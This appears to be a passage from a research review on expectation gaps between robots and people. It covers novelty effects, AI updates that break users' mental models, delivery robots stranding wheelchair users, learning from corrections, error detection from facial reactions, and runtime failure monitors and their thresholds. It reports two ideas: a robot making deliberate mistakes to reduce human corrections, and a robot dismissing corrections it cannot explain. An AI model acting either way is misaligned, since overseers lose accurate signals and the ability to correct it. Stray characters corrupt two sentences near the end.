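Snackbot's first two or three visits show the novelty effect, a temporary change in how people treat a technology because it is new. The effect can make early results look too good, but ratings don't always keep falling afterwards. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned users at six points. Ratings dropped at first and rose again after longer use. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. A company that ended its trial during the dip could have abandoned a robot that people would have come to like.

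Average ratings can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose six owners rate a robot 5 out of 7 and four rate it 2, for an average of 3.8. If the four stop using it and stop answering questionnaires, the average rises to 5, although nobody has changed their mind. This is one reason to ask the people who gave up, as the same team did in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, again with 70 robots over six months. Such work is slow. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months to learn what happens after the novelty wears off.

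People can use a robot less without being disappointed in it. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a typical family used its robot less as the novelty faded, but use of jokes and dances fell much faster than use of the core activities. Families said the fun features had still helped them connect with the robot and build a routine. An operator looking only at total hours would have concluded that the product was failing.

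People may also respond less to a robot as they get to know it. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) tested a robot that prompted people to stand up during breaks. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately, and they were active for less time. The novelty may have worn off. Participants may also have realised that the robot wouldn't react to what they did, or felt less need to be polite to it. In the office where Snackbot was used, though, at least some people became politer over time, perhaps because colleagues were listening.

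Most studies of robots in public places can't detect this kind of change. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that they usually look at isolated encounters or pool encounters from different people, and that little work follows the same individuals. If regulars are getting bored but delighted newcomers keep arriving, the weekly average can stay flat.

Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, compared groups in a way that helps separate novelty from a real decline in the robot. Sixty people each taught 25 household objects to a robot with an arm, five in each of five sessions, then asked it to find objects on a table and point to them. Each participant's robot used one of three learning methods. The first trained only on the latest session's objects and so forgot the earlier ones, the second was designed to limit forgetting, and the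 third stored all the old data and retrained on everything.

People's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, competence and usability fell significantly over the sessions if it forgot objects they had already taught it. Novelty wearing off can't easily explain this, because it should happen at about the same speed in all three groups, and the fall depended on forgetting. A single session would have missed the effect, because the robot would have had nothing earlier to forget. Participants didn't report that teaching became more burdensome, even when the robot forgot, so an operator who asked only about effort would not have learned of the problem. They didn't find the robot very trustworthy or competent with any of the methods, which suggests that they expected more from it than remembering.

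### Updates that are better on average

Forgetting makes a robot obviously worse, but an update that makes a robot better overall can also create a gap between what people expect and what it does. Suppose a family has learned that their household robot handles glasses safely but drops plates, so they carry the plates themselves. An update halves total breakages, but the robot now drops wine glasses, which the family still trusts it to carry.

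In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with software that gives advice. They use the term "mental model" for a person's idea of when a system is right, which is a kind of predictive expectation. In their experiment, online workers decided whether objects such as blue squares were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could also choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

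After 75 of the 150 rounds, some groups got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. This compatible update improved the team's results. For another group, Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right, and these workers did worse than those who had received no update. Results settled again once people had learned the new pattern of errors.

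The payments show why the damage can be so large. Suppose Marvin is always wrong about blue squares, which are 20 of every 100 objects. A worker who has learned this computes those 20, accepts the other 80 and earns $3.20. Then an update makes Marvin right about all blue squares but wrong about 15 other objects. If the worker keeps the old habit, they accept 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones and earn $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. That is less than the $1.00 a newcomer would earn by accepting everything. Even perfect relearning would bring only $3.40, 20 cents more than before the update.

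Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so the new versions got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old ones had got right, even though they scored better on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. That measure doesn't count mistakes, and where compatibility was as low as 0.40, the new version may well have made more of them overall.

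A high compatibility score isn't always reassuring either. In the paper's main example, a doctor has learned to trust a system's advice about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but it now makes mistakes on these patients. If all of its errors are new, it still gets right 93 of every 95 answers the old version got right, so its compatibility is about 98%, but the other 2% are cases the doctor no longer checks.

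Developers can train for compatibility by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

A larger λ preserves more of the old successes. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss in performance, but the loss grew as they sought more. The penalty depends on knowing which answers are right, which is harder for a robot's manners than for a credit decision. When Waymo made its cars more assertive, for instance, a car could startle a pedestrian without making any error that such a penalty would count.

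Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users can't tell how or why an update changed a system. He notes that copies of the same medical software can also become different if each hospital updates its own copy on local data. If robots were updated this way, a nurse who worked with the same model at two hospitals could learn a habit at one that was wrong at the other.

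Using a system after an update does not always help people understand it. In *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied drivers' understanding of assistance features that manufacturers can change remotely. Drivers who had tried a new collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it, but understood it no better. Trying a system that helped control the car improved their understanding but not necessarily their confidence. Features that worked as before helped drivers, while inconsistencies between the old and new systems made the new one harder to understand.

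A robot could instead show its user what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people, who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the program switched to a ready-made policy that agreed better with the corrections. In the group that had to accept every update, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, even though they followed people's own corrections.

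The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. People who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly for 42.0% of harmful updates, which is worse than guessing. People who saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly for 72.7%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and the first group felt more strongly that it could see the effect of its feedback. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor guide to which demonstration a robot should give.

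The program needed a score that defined exactly what counted as good in order to find the most revealing board. No household robot has such a score for what its family considers good. But a robot could still look for situations in which its old and new policies act most differently, and let the family judge which is better. *AutoPreview* (2021) applies a similar idea to cars by letting drivers preview an updated autopilot before they buy or install it, though this doesn't help pedestrians.

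### People who never chose the robot

Pavement delivery robots mostly meet people who haven't ordered anything from them. Many can step aside, but people in wheelchairs or on mobility scooters often can't. Girma (2020) quotes Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a delivery robot on the kerb ramp she needed. She climbed the kerb beside it "in a panic", which is painful and could have left her stuck halfway up.

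A similar case occurred in September 2025, when a delivery robot in West Hollywood blocked a woman on a mobility scooter. The pavement was too narrow for her to pass, and the kerb was too high for her to go around by the road. According to the blog Failure First, a video of the encounter drew more than 20 million views. The British walking charity Living Streets says the robots are programmed to stay on the pavement, so if there is no room to pass and no dropped kerb nearby, neither the robot nor the person can get out of the way. It adds that a white cane or guide dog can't reliably detect the robots.

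Stopping is a sensible default for an engineer worried about collisions, and it rarely bothers anyone in an open test area, but on a kerb ramp it can strand a person in traffic. The robot may represent "person ahead" and "kerb" but not "the only ramp this person can use", so waiting counts as good behaviour by every measure it has. The Danish basement robots caused similar trouble, although the porters could lock them in a room.

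Nobody knows how common these encounters are. Policy Options cites a five-day study on a university campus in Arizona in 2021 that recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and 60 moderate-risk encounters. The robots were mostly to blame. That is 20 incidents a day, but the study's share of encounters that were risky can't be calculated without the total number. Policy Options also warns that small field observations can't capture exceptional situations, and a robot meeting a wheelchair user at a kerb ramp may be one.

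Bystanders also get little chance to learn. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) gave blind participants three sessions over three weeks with a robot that guided them, because people often behave differently with a new device than they do once they are used to it. A blind pedestrian who meets a delivery robot gets no such practice, and may not know that the obstacle is a robot or what it will do next.

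Gioino (2026) reports in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* that Coco's delivery robots will share information about the obstacles they detect with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Warnings about a blocked pavement could be useful to people who have the app, but they won't help a wheelchair user waiting in the road for a robot to leave the ramp.

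## How can a robot tell from people's reactions that its behaviour is unwanted?

A delivery robot blocking a kerb ramp gets very little information from the person it has stranded. People who work beside a robot arm can at least push it aside, which is a fairly clear sign that it should have done something else, but the robot still has to work out why they pushed. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may be protecting the laptop, making room for an elbow or just being clumsy.

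### Inferring wishes from choices

Methods for inferring people's wishes usually treat them as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. If a person can steer a robot along one of several paths, the model gives each path a probability

P(path) ∝ exp(β × reward of the path).

The reward is the robot's current guess at what the person values. β, a non-negative number, measures how well that guess explains the person's choices. If β is zero, all paths are equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always picks the path with the highest reward. Inverse reward design uses the same kind of formula.

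Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk and scores paths only by their length. The short path runs over a laptop and scores 1 point more than the long path around it. With β = 2, a person would choose the long path with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The person steers the arm onto the long path five times out of five, which has a probability of 0.12⁵, or about 0.00002. With β = 0, each choice is a coin toss, so the probability is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, which is more than a thousand times higher. Any β above zero makes the long path less likely than a coin toss would, so the best estimate is exactly zero, which means that path length doesn't explain this person's choices.

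In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a low β, which means the robot's features explain the person's behaviour poorly, as a sign that the robot lacks a feature. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, so a robot without the right feature would attribute a correction to some feature it did have. Here the robot estimates β together with its feature weights, holding the overall size of the weights constant because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same probabilities. If β comes out low for every possible set of weights, the robot probably can't represent what the person cares about.

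In the main example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot knows three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. A computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table gave the right weights and a high β. A real person's less tidy demonstration also gave the right weights, but a somewhat lower β. The researchers then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot did not know. The robot's belief spread over all possible weights, at the lowest values of β.

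A push is harder to interpret than a full demonstration, because the robot has to do it while moving. It first works out how the push would change its planned path, and how much that would change each feature it knows. It then looks for the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push (seven for this arm, one per joint) and λ expresses how much people dislike effort. Suppose λ = 1 and the robot knows only the cup's height above the table. Someone pushes almost straight down, with ‖u‖² = 10 and ‖u\*‖² = 9, so β̂ = 3.5. If the person instead twists the arm to keep the cup upright, the height hardly changes and a tiny push would have done the same, say ‖u\*‖² = 1. Then β̂ is only about 0.4, because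 most of the effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so a light enough push gets a high β̂ even if no feature explains it. Bobu and colleagues calibrated the estimates on pushes whose purpose they knew, which should help with pushes of ordinary strength.

A robot that gets a low β̂ can stop and ask what the person meant. The paper also suggests that an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on, which protects it from learning something false. But asking is much better for finding expectation gaps, because the dismissed corrections are the ones about things the robot has never considered.

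### Carelessness or a missing feature

A careless person also produces a β near zero. Someone who steers at random takes the long path about half the time, and path length explains their choices no better than it explains those of someone protecting a laptop. The robot should largely ignore the careless person and question the other one, but it can't tell them apart from β alone. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) lists this confusion among the main obstacles to detecting misalignment. It is arguably the central one, because real corrections are always somewhat noisy and a robot in use may have to judge from only a few of them.

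Consistent choices are evidence that a person isn't steering at random. A person who was would choose the long path five times out of five only once in 32 attempts on average. But β doesn't capture this consistency, because under β = 0 every sequence of five choices is equally probable. The robot also needs to consider the hypothesis that the person cares about a feature it can't represent. Suppose such a person would take the long path 95% of the time. Five long paths in a row would then have a probability of 0.77, about 25 times higher than under random steering. If the robot initially assigned a 10% probability to a missing feature and 90% to carelessness, it should now assign 73% to the missing feature. After ten long paths in a row, it should assign nearly 99%.

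Consistent reactions don't show which feature the person is responding to, though. The person may be avoiding the laptop, the colleague sitting behind it or the edge of the desk, or may find it easier to push to the right. Moving the laptop and watching what the person does next would rule out some of these explanations.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Bobu and Peng call it "feature confusion" when a person cares about something outside the robot's representation but the robot's features happen to explain the correction anyway. If the robot also has a feature for distance to the wall, and the long path runs closer to the wall, the robot may infer with a high β that the person likes coffee near walls, and so have no reason to ask. The more features a robot has, the more false explanations can fit a correction, and only varied corrections will eventually rule them out. This is a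 serious limitation for large neural networks. The 2020 experiments used only a handful of features, so they don't show how well the method would work with thousands.

### When somebody moves the laptop

A robot can also have the right feature and fail to apply it. Suppose it learned to keep coffee away from a laptop that always stood in the same place. Its "distance to laptop" feature may measure distance to that place instead. If somebody moves the laptop and then pushes the arm away from it, no feature explains the push and β̂ is low, just as it would be if the robot had never learned about laptops. A robot that learned a new feature each time this happened would collect near-duplicates, and might later attach a preference to the wrong one.

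*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to tell the two cases apart. To calculate what the push would have meant where the laptop used to stand, the robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path by the distance the laptop has moved, then estimates β̂ again for each feature. If a feature now explains the push, that feature is tied to the laptop's position and has failed to generalise, so the robot moves it to the laptop's new position. If no feature explains the push, the robot treats a feature as missing and asks the person to teach it that feature.

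They tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm at a table with a laptop and a vase, and applied pushes with a mouse cursor. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on both the planned and corrected paths, so the correction didn't show up in the robot's representation. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero, so the robot attributed the push to the laptop. When the push concerned the vase, which had not moved, the robot could explain it with an existing feature, without any shift.

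These examples show that the calculation can work, but not how often it would work. The tests don't include a feature the robot had never learned, so they cover only one of the two diagnoses. The method also assumes that each push concerns one feature, and somebody has to choose the threshold between a low and a high β̂. Lourenço and colleagues leave open the question of how to tell a faulty representation from a faulty model of how people behave.

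### People correct good and bad robots differently

The usual model of people has faults, some of which depend on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. If left alone, the robot would succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Its motion was either efficient ("predictable"), exaggerated to show the goal early ("legible") or deliberately misleading ("illegible"). Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

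People corrected the good robot earlier and more often than the bad one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the good robot more. People failed to correct 2.8% of the good robot's impending failures, compared with 11.3% of the bad robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the bad robot's. With legible motion, they typically stopped the good robot with 16% of its path still to go, and the bad one with 4%. The difference was similar with predictable motion.

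Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one 16. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against fatigue.

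Legible motion mattered less than the researchers had expected. They found no evidence that it made people correct the robot earlier or helped them judge whether a correction was necessary. Across the study, people who pushed harder tended to correct the robot more precisely, but the correlation was weak, and with the bad robot it was significantly weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion. This is a problem for the formula for β̂, in which wasted effort counts as a sign that the person had something else in mind.

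A robot that treats every uncorrected action as approved would mistake failures for successes most often when it is performing badly and most needs correction. On average, people let about 5 of the bad robot's 48 failures pass, along with nearly all of its 16 successes, so about a quarter of the attempts they left uncorrected were failures. For the good robot, about 1% were. (The paper gives 4.1% for the bad robot and 7.1% for the good one, but those figures are incompatible with its other error rates.)

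The paper suggests that a competent robot might occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose, to keep people from correcting it needlessly. According to the study's results, this could also make people miss more of its real failures.

### Smiles, grimaces and false alarms

Most people who dislike what a robot does will never push it, but they may frown, laugh or say something to a friend. Researchers call such cues social signals. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks with no experimenter present. Some of its errors were deliberate, such as leaving out the cup, and others were accidental. The 49 customers reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors, but they also reacted to many things other than errors.

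| Reaction | During errors (% of 43 errors) | Outside errors (% of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |

The comparison is rough, because people have more time to smile during a whole visit than during a single error. Still, a smile or a lean was almost useless as evidence of an error. People grimaced or helped only during errors, but each reaction appeared in fewer than half of them. Reactions took 19 seconds on average to appear, although the delay varied widely.

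Some customers reacted because the robot got something right. One who had seen it fail before said, "Oh it worked this time." A surprised face can mean the robot did better than expected. Others mistook deliberate behaviour for an error, such as the robot's use of two cups to keep the drink from being too hot to hold. These were real expectation gaps, but a detector trained on the engineers' list of errors would count the reactions as false alarms.

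The annual ERR@HRI competition tests how well programs detect robot errors from such signals. Its organisers supply recordings and a baseline program for other teams to beat. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, which used sessions between 23 employees and a robot well-being coach. The baseline detected the robot's mistakes with 71% accuracy. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored about 83%, because mistakes took up only 17% of the test time.

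*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) distinguished system errors, which are failures by the system's standards, from user errors, which are failures by the user's standards. It counted a user error when someone tried to interrupt and correct the robot. In 16 hours of conversation with a social robot or a voice assistant, there were 414 system errors and 224 user errors. The published scores imply that the baseline program for system errors caught 34 of 86 in the test recordings, with 163 false alarms, and that the one for user errors caught 9 of 31, with 97 false alarms. The test sessions probably lasted about three hours in total, so a robot that paused at every suspected system error would have stopped needlessly almost once a minute. The program for user errors classified 97% of short windows of the recordings correctly, but only because about 97% of them contained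 no user error.

For the latest edition of the challenge, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) released webcam videos of 45 people watching robots and humans fail, with a few clips in which nothing went wrong. The baseline program's scores imply that it recognised 259 of 283 failures but also labelled 39 of the 43 harmless clips as failures. Another task was to tell from 29 people's faces whether they expected an action to end badly. The baseline's AUC on this task was 0.564, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "badly" clip than to a randomly chosen "well" clip.

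Three teams beat the baseline in at least one task in 2026, and two did so in 2025, so better results than these are possible. But these results suggest that a robot shouldn't change its behaviour because of a facial expression alone.

A robot could respond to a person's expression by asking whether something is wrong. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that monitored people's faces and speech while they worked with it. If someone seemed to react to an error while the arm was moving, or within three seconds after it stopped, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person confirmed that all was well, the arm became less sensitive to reactions for a while. People could also report errors without being asked.

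In a study with 28 people, half used this robot and half used one that relied entirely on their reports. The robot that asked detected every error people noticed in both an assembly task and a packing task. Reactions alone accounted for 38.5% of its detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, and people reported the rest. It was about two seconds faster than the other robot, taking 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in assembly. The paper doesn't report how often the robot asked needlessly, but participants seemed to like the questions. However, each person used the robot for less than an hour, and they might like the questions less after a month.

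### Silence is not approval

Better software can't detect a reaction that a person doesn't show. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each of the robot's remarks, people pressed a button to indicate whether the remark had been a mistake. The researchers therefore knew what each person had thought, rather than having to infer it as in most earlier studies.

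Their best program had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same design reached 0.78 on short internet clips of obviously confused people, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it. The researchers then gave 20 of the robot recordings, without sound, to 17 human raters. The raters were right 56% of the time and agreed with one another no more than they would by chance. They recognised half of the mistakes and wrongly reported a mistake in 41% of the other clips. Six of the 20 clips contained a mistake, so when a rater reported none, the chance that the clip contained one fell only from 30% to about 27%.

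Speech would probably have helped the raters. The button may also have made people less expressive, because it gave them a way to complain. Even so, many people noticed a mistake and gave no sign of it that a stranger could see.

People keep quiet about a robot's errors for various reasons. In Stiber, Taylor and Huang's study, one participant had not planned to report an error because "I wasn't sure it would be able to fix it." Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. At the coffee robot, groups said something informative about 96% of errors, but people on their own did so for only 15%. As they got used to the robot, several regular customers stopped watching it and looked at their phones or walked away, so it would have had fewer reactions to interpret.

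Some people fix the problem themselves, as the Danish kitchen staff did. If a coffee customer puts a cup in place by hand and the robot records only whether the customer got a coffee, it will count this as a success. And if nobody was in the kitchen when the household robot threw away the child's drawing, there was no reaction for it to observe. By the time the parents notice, it may be folding laundry, and it could easily attribute their anger to that instead.

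## What can automatic monitoring of one robot or a whole fleet detect?

When nobody is there to react to what a robot does, any warning has to come from its own sensors and software. A runtime monitor is a program that checks these while the robot works and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. The alarm can stop the robot, start a recovery routine or call a person. Most monitors for learned policies look for signs that the robot will fail its task, which is narrower than looking for behaviour people don't want.

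### Signs that a policy is in trouble

The simplest warning sign a monitor can detect is unfamiliar input. The monitor converts each camera image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the closest one recorded in earlier successful runs. But a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. Agia tested monitors on simulated robots closing a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs, and three monitors of this kind raised a false alarm in every successful run.

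Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, looks for inconsistent plans instead. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again. Suppose a robot plans 16 movements and makes 8 of them before replanning. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so the monitor can compare them. Two plans may differ even when all is well, because these policies pick at random among several good options. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time, measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one, and keeps a running total:

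η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

The monitor raises an alarm when a running total, η, passes a threshold. An arm that keeps switching between going left and right of a vase quickly raises this total.

A robot that has stalled or is putting a cup in the wrong cupboard can still make consistent plans, so the consistency check misses these failures. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The model receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing. It needs video because, when given only a single image, it classified every box-closing run as a failure. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, so Sentinel uses it to detect slow failures and relies on the consistency check for sudden ones. The robot stops if either part raises an alarm.

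The table gives the percentage of failures detected, followed by the percentage of successful runs with a false alarm.

| Task | Consistency check | Progress check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated, mostly erratic failures) | 99 / 6 | 77 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 100 / 10 |

In other simulated tests, where the policy mostly failed without moving erratically, the consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures and the combination caught 93%. The chair test had 10 failures and 10 successes, so a single run changes that test's percentages by ten points.

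Sentinel detects problems that have already begun, while *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) tries to predict them. The robot learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the robot's action. The monitor uses this model to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It checks whether they look unlike the human demonstrations, and a classifier estimates whether they lead to failure. The classifier learns from deployment data, in which the moments just before a human supervisor takes over count as examples of failure, so collecting these examples doesn't require letting the robot fail.

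After three rounds of work and retraining, a real robot packing coffee pods succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with human help on request, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method. In gear assembly, the figures were 82.9% and 70.0%. These results are for the robot and its helper together. The monitor's alarms overlapped only partly with the moments people had labelled as failures, scoring between 0.21 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the earlier methods did worse.

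More recent monitors can assess a movement before the robot makes it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained one on successful and failed runs to estimate the risk of each proposed sequence of actions. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.80, with 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.71 for folding cloth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The prediction added only 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time.

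Other monitors use the activity inside the policy's network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits this activity into features that each correspond to something a person can name. If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the gripper is probably about to close too early. In simulation, the monitor caught 99% of one policy's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successes. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. Its written explanations were less reliable, and identified the right failure in only 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score.

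*OGAM* (2026) checks which object in the image the policy is attending to. Rewording instructions that four policies had followed perfectly lowered their success rates to between 48% and 92%. The monitor stopped 87–100% of the failing runs and 3–5% of the successful ones. In most of the failures it did not catch, the policy attended to the right object but the arm missed it.

### How well a clock does

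Some of these detection rates may be high largely because of how the tests end. A run usually stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot keeps trying until a time limit. If successes take 20 to 30 seconds and failures run to a 60-second limit, an alarm that simply goes off after 31 seconds would catch every failure with no false alarms.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tried such a clock on test runs that other teams had published. On Sentinel's runs, the clock's balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00, and neither the consistency check nor any vision-language model was significantly better in any set. On the real chair task, the best model scored 0.95 and the clock 0.90, a difference too small to establish with 20 runs. On simulated runs still going after a quarter of the time limit, where a clock can do no better than guessing, the consistency check scored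 between 0.49 and 0.63. In a further experiment with 816 new runs, the clock scored 0.500 when all runs lasted the same length of time and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

The monitors can still be useful, because a clock raises the alarm late. Ahmed and colleagues found that a clock would have raised it 49 to 158 steps after a failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for their monitor. Li and colleagues also found that the clock was never significantly better than a recent monitor called FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. But a robot that has taken far longer than usual probably needs help, and a clock takes almost no resources to run, so developers of a more elaborate monitor should have to show how much it adds.

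### Setting the alarm threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a monitor's score may go before it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration is a way of setting this threshold from successful runs. Suppose engineers record 19 of them, note the highest score in each, and use the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of coming top and causing a false alarm. In general, with M runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score in position

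⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

counting from the lowest and rounding up. With 50 runs and δ = 5%, that is the 49th. Ten runs, the number Agia had for the chair, are too few for a 5% guarantee, since even the highest score only limits the chance to 1 in 11.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. With 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that their threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

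The guarantee also covers only successful runs. A monitor that gave random scores would meet it and still miss 95% of failures. Agia points out that a guarantee about detecting failures would require calibrating on failed runs too.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it flags only 5% of successful tasks. Suppose a household robot fails 2% of its tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those failures. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

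The ranking argument doesn't hold under distribution shift. If a robot calibrated in a tidy laboratory moves into a cluttered kitchen, all its scores may rise, and a successful run is then much more likely to score above all the calibration runs. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation runs. On tasks the monitor hadn't seen, the rate was 26.5%. A shift can also lower the scores of failing runs, so that the monitor misses failures without anyone noticing.

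One partial remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and clutter to the scene, reworded the instructions, ran the policy again, and used these runs to train and calibrate the monitor. The monitor then separated failures from successes better for both policies tested on real robots, but for one of them it was still poor. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Like a scenario library, the approach also depends on somebody guessing which changes the robot will meet.

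### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm may come too late to help. In the same study, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of a simulation at regular points and restarted the robot from them more than 128,000 times. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failed runs had a saved point from which the robot had at least a 50% chance of success if it carried on, by the study's cautious estimate. A scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, backed off and tried again, raised the number to 34. Under some other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely.

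False alarms also interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to stopping and resetting the task, and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful attempt. The policy had about 6.3 successes for each failure. A perfect detector that stopped every doomed attempt at the first step would save about 0.23 per failure, while each false alarm would add about 1.3 for the reset and a fresh attempt. Theσ saving from one failure would therefore offset only about 0.18 false alarms, so the detector would give no net benefit if it接 interrupted more than 2.8% of successful attempts. Across both policies, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. Real monitors detected failures late and raised more false alarms than their savings could offset, and none demonstrably reduced the total penalty in the study's two main settings.

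This result depends a lot on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, without breaking anything. If each failure also did damage equivalent to five resets, and an immediate stop prevented it, the same formula would allow false alarms in roughly 40% of successful attempts. A household robot could reasonably stop at even weak signs of trouble when carrying wine glasses or emptying things into the bin, but carry on when folding towels.

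### Counting events across a fleet

A company with thousands of robots can also look for patterns that no single robot would show. Suppose 1,000 household robots produce an average of 2 complaints a week about belongings thrown away, and 5 arrive in the week after an update. If complaints arrive independently at a steady average rate μ, the chance of exactly k in a week follows the Poisson formula:

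P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

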